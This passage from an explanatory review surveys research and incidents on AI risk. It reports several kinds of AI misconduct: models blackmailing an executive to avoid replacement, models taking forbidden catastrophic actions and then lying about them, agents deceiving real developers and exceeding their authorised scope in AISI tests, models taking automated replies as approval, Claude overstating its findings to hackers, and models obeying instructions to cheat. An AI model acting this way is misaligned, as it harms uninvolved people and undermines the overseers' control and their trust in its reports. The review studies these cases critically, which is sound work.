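Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this sort about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they also estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at least a little.

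People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps the AI group had the higher completion rate. AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and finished about six days sooner. It helped less with assembling DNA, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

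According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The two trials fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found a factor of 4.16 for the accuracy of answers, while Hong and colleagues found a factor of about 1.4 for the completion of physical tasks. Because the trials measured different outcomes, comparing the two factors does not show how large the gap is.

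One of the people who ran the laboratory trial discussed its limits in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. The trial may underestimate what a determined person could do, because many participants were slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong. In other ways the trial was easier than real life, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

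The trial also tested only novices. A trained biologist would recognise more of a model's mistakes and ask better questions, but might need less help. The METR post calls for trials with experts but warns that they will be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

AI companies released four new frontier models while the trial was under way, and many more have followed. The estimate of 1.4 and its upper limit of 2.62 are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The METR post recommends a new trial roughly every six months, but the first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have reported results by October 2026. The first trial did establish how rarely novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and this gives later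 trials a baseline.

### AI against expert persuaders

A model can do all the work of persuasion by itself, without a laboratory, so the useful comparison is with the people a campaign might otherwise hire. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. The team included researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

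In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The median conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, and the researchers subtracted this group's change from everyone else's.

AI beat every group of human persuaders, even though the best of them could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research.

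| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Here too, the result depends on the comparison group, since AI's lead over ordinary members of the public is twice its lead over coached debaters. The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

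The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing which claims were false. The researchers told the AI to persuade by giving information and didn't test an instruction to lie, but these findings suggest that a campaign that ignored accuracy would be only slightly less persuasive.

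In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This is better evidence than an opinion score because people gave up real money, though at most £1 each.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation may matter most just before a vote or a payment, though an AI can also be used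 to talk to the same person again.

Outside an experiment, the AI would first have to get people to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and few voters will spend 14 minutes typing to a stranger about housing policy without pay. Canvassers might also do better in person. But the experiments show that somebody who can reach an audience by text no longer needs skilled persuaders, or even persuaders who agree with the message. That could help a small charity compete with a large one, or a fraudster who could never hire enough staff.

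### Cheating through a machine

A canvasser can also refuse a job that seems wrong. Writers who fear AI-enabled coups expect obedient machines to remove such refusals. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested a very small version of this idea in experiments published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They first studied the people who give the orders, then the people and machines that receive them.

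In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and could earn between one and six cents for each, depending on the number they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95 per cent of them were honest. The rest had a machine report for them:

- Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 2". About 75 per cent of them were honest.
- Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. About half chose the honest set.
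- The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

A second experiment, in which people could decide whether to use the machine, gave nearly the same results.

Part of the difference comes from the categories. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, compared with one of the three sets of examples, so someone choosing at random would have counted as a cheat six times in seven with the dial and two times in three with the examples. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the size of the numbers reported, and their main findings held. They suggest that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out what this means and tell himself he never asked it to misreport anything.

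This kind of instruction is hard to classify as either a harmful request or a careless one. The owner of the bottle factory in Norbert Wiener's example did not want to go bankrupt, but many of the people who turned the dial presumably knew what would follow and were content not to say it.

The machines in these two experiments were simple programs that followed their settings. In the third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English for a human agent and for an AI model. By their own description, about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked the AI to cheat more than the human. The researchers then gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who earned more if they complied. They later also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

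People and machines nearly always followed honest instructions, but they differed when told to cheat as much as possible. In the die-rolling task, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of these requests and the other three models with 98 per cent, while about half of the human agents refused and lost money by doing so.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax task, in which participants declared their earnings and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The models were somewhat less likely to cheat a charity, but each still complied more often than not. Across the two tasks, when told to cheat fully, human agents complied roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the time and machines roughly 60 to 95 per cent.

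Warnings reduced the cheating, but how much depended on their wording and position. In the die-rolling task, GPT-4 usually reported the rolls honestly after any of the warnings. The other three models mostly went on cheating after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. A company can add such a ban automatically if it knows in advance what its customers might cheat at, but a general-purpose assistant has too many uses for anyone to list them all. Anyone running a freely available model on their own computer can also leave the ban out.

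The experiments support the claim that replacing people with machines can remove a check on dishonest orders. The stakes were very low, though, since a participant could earn at most 60 cents from the dice, and a model that misreports a die roll might still refuse to help with something obviously violent. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and developers may have made later ones more or less willing to refuse. Refusal is only one of the things that restrain people. Köbis and colleagues note that an instruction to a machine may leave more evidence than a word to a colleague. After trying both kinds of delegation, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

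### A simulated attack on a network

For some harmful tasks, a compliant AI is of little use unless it can work for hours without help. AISI built a test of this called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The test measures how much a model can finish after someone tells it to attack, but it doesn't measure uplift because it doesn't compare human attackers working with and without AI.

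In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to take over the whole network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer version was twice as reliable, since a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

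A small change in reliability at each step can greatly change how often a model completes a long task. If all 32 steps of the attack were equally difficult and independent, a model that succeeded at 96.3 per cent of them would finish the attack 30 per cent of the time, and one that succeeded at 98.4 per cent would finish it 60 per cent of the time. These figures are only a guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry them. They are still a reason not to dismiss the modest help that novices got at individual steps in the laboratory trial, since a little more help at each step could eventually greatly increase how many finish.

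AISI's simulated networks had known weaknesses and no defenders. The model started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. These simplifications could matter a lot. By the same calculation, if defenders had a 5 per cent chance of stopping the attack at each step, the model that finished 60 per cent of the time would finish only about 12 per cent of the time.

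AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The results may understate what models can do, because the models' performance was still improving when they reached AISI's limit on how much text they could process. AISI is now adding active defences to its tests. It also points out that defenders can use the same skills to find weaknesses first, so a higher score does not necessarily make companies less safe.

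### From uplift to risk

Even a large uplift need not increase the risk of a disaster by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a scenario in which a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated this result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

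The two numbers could both be right if, for example, novices of this kind account for a quarter of the present risk. If AI multiplied their part by five and left the rest unchanged, the total would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 5, or twice what it was. The forecasters may have reasoned differently. Besides laboratory skill, an attacker needs the intent to cause an outbreak, the materials, a way to avoid being caught and a way to spread the disease. AI might help with some of these much more than with others.

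People with such intentions are presumably very rare, and a trial of 153 volunteers cannot estimate how many there are or how AI would change their plans. The other experiments have similar gaps. Köbis and colleagues measured how often a model would cheat for a few cents, and AISI measured how often one could take over a network that nobody was defending. Together, these experiments show that AI models will carry out some harmful instructions that many people would refuse, and can finish some difficult tasks without being conscious or hostile. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would also require knowing how often people will give such instructions in earnest and how well everyone else will defend themselves.

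## Experiments on whether AI systems depart from their instructions

The models that misreported die rolls in experiments by Köbis and colleagues were following people's instructions. Other experiments test whether a model will do something its instructions did not ask for or did not allow. Researchers usually put the model in a simulated job with a role, a task, tools such as an email account, and limits on what it may do. They make the task hard to complete within those limits, then run the same situation many times and count how often the model keeps to the limits.

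How often an AI system departs from its instructions in an experiment depends on the situation as well as the model. An experiment that removes most of the system's other options can show whether it can depart from its instructions, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The most useful experiments therefore compare versions of a situation that differ in only one respect.

### Blackmail at a simulated company

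In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study published by Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the model had standing instructions to promote American industry. It then read that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model with another AI system that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody suggested using the affair against him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

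In this version, the company's new direction conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, and the company was about to replace the model. When Lynch and colleagues removed the goal conflict but kept the threat of replacement, many models still resorted to blackmail at substantial rates. When they removed both, only Gemini 2.5 Flash did so, in a single run.

That last condition is evidence against hostility, because a hostile model could have used the affair against the executive whether or not he planned to replace it.

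The blackmail is harder to explain in the condition with no goal conflict. Instrumental convergence would give an agent a reason to stay in operation until it had finished its task, but an agent that cared only about the task would gain little from blackmail, because a successor with the same goal could finish the task instead. Two explanations fit the blackmail rates. The models may have had something like an aim of staying in operation, which no instruction gave them, or they may have reproduced what a cornered character does in a thriller.

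Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and that they knew of no such case in real use. When they added explicit instructions against this behaviour, it became less common but did not stop.

### A weapon that needs permission

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed!*, ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models. In 4,800 of them, an agent made decisions for a country at war or for a biology laboratory. It chose from a short list that included one catastrophic action, such as a nuclear strike. A second AI model described what happened next, and each of the agent's actions had a 75 per cent chance of turning out badly. A simulation ended when the agent took the catastrophic action or after 30 rounds.

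Most of the models took the action in some runs, at rates from 13 to 99 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never took it in the war scenarios. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, took it unusually often.

However, the catastrophic action was disobedient only if the agent had first asked a supervisor for permission, which was always refused. The agent had full authority to act, and its instructions only encouraged it to ask, so launching a strike without asking broke no rule. The share of catastrophic runs that included a request ranged from none to 80 per cent.

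Xu and colleagues then made permission compulsory for one of the models, GPT-4o, and ran each of the four scenarios 1,000 times. With a supervisor who refused every request, the agent took the catastrophic action in 16 of the 4,000 runs, 12 times without asking and four times after being refused. They rightly conclude that restrictions in ordinary language do not guarantee safety, and even one unauthorised nuclear strike would be unacceptable. But the instruction worked in 99.6 per cent of runs, and the alarming rates came from agents that were free to decide for themselves.

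GPT-4o took the catastrophic action more often when the researchers described it as effective and when more of the model's earlier moves had failed, and less often when they described worse consequences. This pattern looks more like a bad trade-off between finishing the task and avoiding harm than a wish to do harm. Adding an option to abandon the task made catastrophic actions much less common, but they were still frequent.

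The other 9,600 runs tested honesty. An investigator questioned agents that had taken the action without asking, and the agents could admit it, deny it, answer vaguely or blame somebody else. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, the share of dishonest answers rose from 15.3 to 72.0 per cent as the researchers made the consequences of admitting responsibility worse. People also lie more when telling the truth has worse consequences for them, and they can do so without hostility towards the person they are lying to.

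Xu and colleagues accept that their simulations may not predict what agents would do in real deployments. The simulations are also unusual in that agents choose from a menu with one catastrophic action, and three out of four moves go wrong.

### What developers have found since

Both studies used models that were several generations old by late 2026, so their rates are poor estimates of current models' behaviour. Developers publish their own tests of new models in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks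 Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI comparison, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

These results do not show that the problem is solved. A week after publication, OpenAI added a warning that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. Astra may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, because the reasoning it writes out before acting is less likely to include incriminating information. If monitors read that reasoning, the number of flags could have fallen partly because they saw less evidence.

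### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

In July 2026, people outside a test were affected by it. The test was run by AISI, the UK government body that had measured how well models attack simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs in which agents using seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

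In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent had mistaken two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in what it found online. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

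Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent. Mythos 5's nine runs may therefore reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to go out of bounds.

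AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. Customers cannot buy the models in this configuration, so the test shows what the models may do without these safeguards rather than what usually happens when the filters are on.

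The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. Nobody had told them not to use the internet this way or deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge.

These facts make the incident look partly like a specification failure. But they cannot explain all of it, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the information to solve the challenge as intended. A person hired to test a simulated network would also hardly need a written rule against deceiving an uninvolved stranger.

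AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence on a difficult task and reports no sign of a separate purpose. On this account, the agent deceived people because it was trying to solve the challenge AISI had given it. The deception was out of scope but did not require hostility or a hidden goal.

### A simulated repeat

AISI then tested whether other models would do something similar, this time with simulated targets and people. It again switched off the cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in September. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. Without being asked to, GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

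A completed attack requires skill as well as willingness, so part of the gap between the models could come from Astra being better at hacking. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the other two. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore describes an agent already stuck on a hard problem, rather than one doing ordinary work.

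AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. This is stronger evidence of disobedience than the July incident, because AISI had now stated the limit it had previously left to common sense.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking for permission is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prevent harm if the model treats almost any answer as approval.

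AISI's and OpenAI's results could both be right, though they seem to conflict. OpenAI's largest comparison used internal coding tasks, whereas AISI recreated one situation in which an earlier model had already misbehaved. A new model could obey instructions more reliably than its predecessor in most of its work, but less reliably when a difficult hacking task goes badly. Help Net Security reports that AISI's researchers find past incidents useful for choosing what to test, but say that finding new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem.

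OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. It shelved the model after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The decision suggests that OpenAI did not see the improvement from Sol to Astra as a reliable trend.

### Are the models only playing a part?

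Language models learn from text that includes thrillers in which a computer uses blackmail to avoid being switched off. A scenario with one compromising email and an approaching deadline resembles the opening of such a story, and the model may simply continue it. If so, the experiment measures how well the model recognises a plot, and the model could behave quite differently in an ordinary office.

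Lynch and colleagues tested this objection by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. If the model misbehaved because it knew that nothing was at stake, we would expect the opposite pattern. But a model's statement is weak evidence of how it represents its situation, and a model playing a character in a story would also say that the situation was real.

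Another reply comes from the July incident, in which the maintainer was a real person. If he had approved the malicious code, it would have made no difference to his users whether the agent was playing a part. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that the website was probably "genuinely real", yet the agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise. This kind of confusion is a risk whenever an agent has real tools.

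The confusion is sometimes reasonable. Anthropic explains that when Claude models broke into real organisations during other tests, their instructions wrongly stated that they were in a simulation without internet access. Correct information might have prevented the break-ins.

In October, AISI's researchers revisited the July incident involving Mythos 5. They gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and let it continue. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that its attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked whether continuing would be harmful, the model often agreed that it would but continued anyway.

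In its reasoning, the model sometimes wrongly concluded that a real target was simulated, but never that a simulated target was real. A model that was merely bad at telling the two apart should make both mistakes. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the reasoning favours whatever lets the model continue its task. The term describes a bias in the written reasoning, whether or not the model feels tempted.

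Anthropic separately replayed the July transcript from a particular point with different models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. If the situation alone had prompted models to play the villain, all four should have attacked about equally often, so the difference suggests that training matters a good deal and that developers can build models that mostly decline.

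The objection does weaken any claim about how often agents misbehave in general. Every rate in these experiments comes from a situation researchers chose because it was likely to cause trouble, and AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results. A model that recognizes a test might act less carefully because nobody can get hurt, or unusually well because it is being watched, so the measured rates could be too high or too low.

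### Hostile answers after training on bad code

The agents described so far showed little sign of wanting anyone to suffer. The experiment that comes closest to producing such a sign is in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they gave the finished model a little more training on a narrow task. In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the hole.

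They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it thought about humans and AI. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. A later version of the study, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reported rates as high as 50 per cent.

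The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code was therefore not enough by itself. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant in the examples quietly harming someone who trusted it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They found that the model's internal activity on a question before the extra training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. They also found a moderate or high overlap between how the training changed that activity on the training examples and how it changed it on the unrelated questions. This overlap fits the idea that the model learned something more general than a bad coding habit, but does not show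 what it learned.

Whether this counts as hostility depends on why the model wrote it. A model can write that humans deserve enslavement without wanting anything, just as a novelist can write a murderer's diary. Most of the answers in the original experiment were unobjectionable, which would be odd if the model had a settled hatred of people. Most likely, training on treacherous examples made the model more likely to write as a treacherous character would.

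These grounds do not justify dismissing the result. If the same character directed an agent with real tools, and the agent chose plans because they hurt people, the agent would aim at harm in Karnofsky's sense, whether or not it felt malice. The experiment shows hostile language but not a hostile aim, because answers to eight questions do not show planning of that kind.

The result also complicates LeCun and Zador's argument that AI has no drive to dominate because it never went through natural selection. Models learn from text written by people, who did go through natural selection, so a model could reproduce human aggression without having evolved any of its own. Betley and colleagues did not intend the model to talk about enslaving people, so developers might also produce such behaviour by accident.

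### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that departs from its instructions might be pursuing some other aim, or it might just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, propose a way to tell how much of a model's error is of each kind. They give a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, so it captures mistakes the model makes consistently. Variance measures how much the results differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues define the model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. Incoherence runs from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

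Suppose an office manager wants ten boxes of paper and asks each of four AI assistants four times to order them. Each assistant's error is the average squared difference between the number it orders and ten.

| Assistant | Boxes ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| C | 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
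| D | 10, 10, 10, 12 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Assistant A behaves as if it wanted 14 boxes, while B's errors are just as large on average but lean in no particular direction. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model has become less erratic. D, for example, is more incoherent than C, although its errors are far smaller and its orders vary less.

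Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

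Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

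Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. This works for an exam question but is often impossible for an agent, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, many serious harms would not require the system to have a goal of its own. Their evidence supports the inference for tasks with a known right answer, but it is less clear whether the inference applies to an agent that breaks out of its assigned scope.

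However, the measure treats any rare failure as incoherent. Suppose the right outcome is no attack, and count an attack as an error of 1. If a model attacks with probability p, its error is p, its bias squared is p², its variance is p(1 − p), and its incoherence is therefore 1 − p. A model that attacked in one run out of a hundred would have an incoherence of 0.99, even if it planned and carried out that attack with perfect consistency. By the same formula, Mythos 5's 83 per cent attack rate in Anthropic's replays gives an incoherence of 0.17. From that point in that transcript, the attack was more systematic than accidental, whatever the model might have done if it had started from the beginning.

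A model can be biased without having a hidden goal, as when it always gives the same wrong date for a battle. Hägele and colleagues distinguish between bias that arises when a model departs from its training objective and bias that arises when the objective is not what its developers really wanted. They think their tasks contained little of the second kind, but they worry that it would come to dominate where an objective is badly specified, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more accurately and with less variation.

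## Recorded cases in which people directed AI to do harm

Nobody had told Mythos 5 to attack the software developers it attacked, but in an earlier campaign people chose the victims and had an AI system do most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group of hackers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry replied that China does not support hacking.

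### A spying campaign run through Claude

Once the hackers had chosen a target, Claude explored its network, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of this tactical work. People decided:

- which organisations to attack
- whether to go from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them
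- whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network
- which data to take and keep

The estimate depends on how work is measured. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. By time, people did between about 1 and 14 per cent of the work. But Claude waited for a person's approval before using the code it had written to break in, so people's share would be much larger if measured by important decisions.

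Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. If that means four or five, the hackers got into about one target in seven. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

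AI can help hackers a lot even when their success rate is low, because it can let them attack more targets in the same time. In an invented example, a team of hackers spends 100 hours on each target and breaks into 40 per cent of them. With AI, it spends 10 hours on each target and breaks into 15 per cent. In 300 hours, the team would break into about one organisation without AI (3 × 0.40 = 1.2) and four or five with it (30 × 0.15 = 4.5). Anthropic gives no figures for the real group working without AI, so its report doesn't show whether that group gained this much.

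Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests like these, but the hackers misrepresented their purpose. They got Claude to obey a harmful instruction, though given the false information it had, Claude was doing something closer to carrying out a reasonable one. The hackers supplied the aim, and all of Claude's reported actions can be explained without assuming it had a goal of its own.

The false reports are the only sign that Claude did something the hackers did not want. An assistant might exaggerate its successes because it had learned to please its boss or because it made mistakes. The exaggeration did not obviously help Claude at the hackers' expense, and it probably protected some of the victims.

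### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security experts doubted Anthropic's account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called it "made up" and others accused the company of overstating what had happened. The researcher Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun told the US senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning that AI companies were stirring up fear to get regulations that suited them.

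The most practical complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the tools and computers that the attackers used. Investigators often publish these so that other organisations can check whether the same group attacked them. According to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, defenders could not tell without them whether they had also been victims.

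Anthropic writes that it notified the affected organisations and the authorities, and shared information with industry partners. This may have helped the victims, but it does not let an outsider check how much of the work Claude did, and it does not answer LeCun's accusation about motive. However, the company admits in its report that hackers fooled Claude and that Claude then gave them false information, which would be odd things to include in an advertisement.

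Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that some researchers argued AI agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human help, and were not much better than hacking tools that had existed for decades. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make the models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why the models would give these attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time.

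Anthropic did not claim that they had. Its figure is the share of the tactical work that Claude did, not how often that work succeeded. A model that fails at most targets and invents some of its findings is fairly similar to the unreliable one that Tentler knew. The claim of autonomy looks less surprising now that AISI has seen a later Claude model take over a simulated network without help, though the real targets presumably had better defences.

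If the critics are right, people directed more of the campaign than Anthropic believes. The case would then be weaker evidence of what AI agents could do in 2025. It would not suggest that Claude had aims of its own, because people's decisions would explain more of the campaign.

### Millions of images on request

In late 2025 and early 2026, far less skilled people used an AI system to harm others on a much larger scale. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social media platform xAI also owns. In late December, users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly.

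Interest grew quickly after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, with people checking a selection, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

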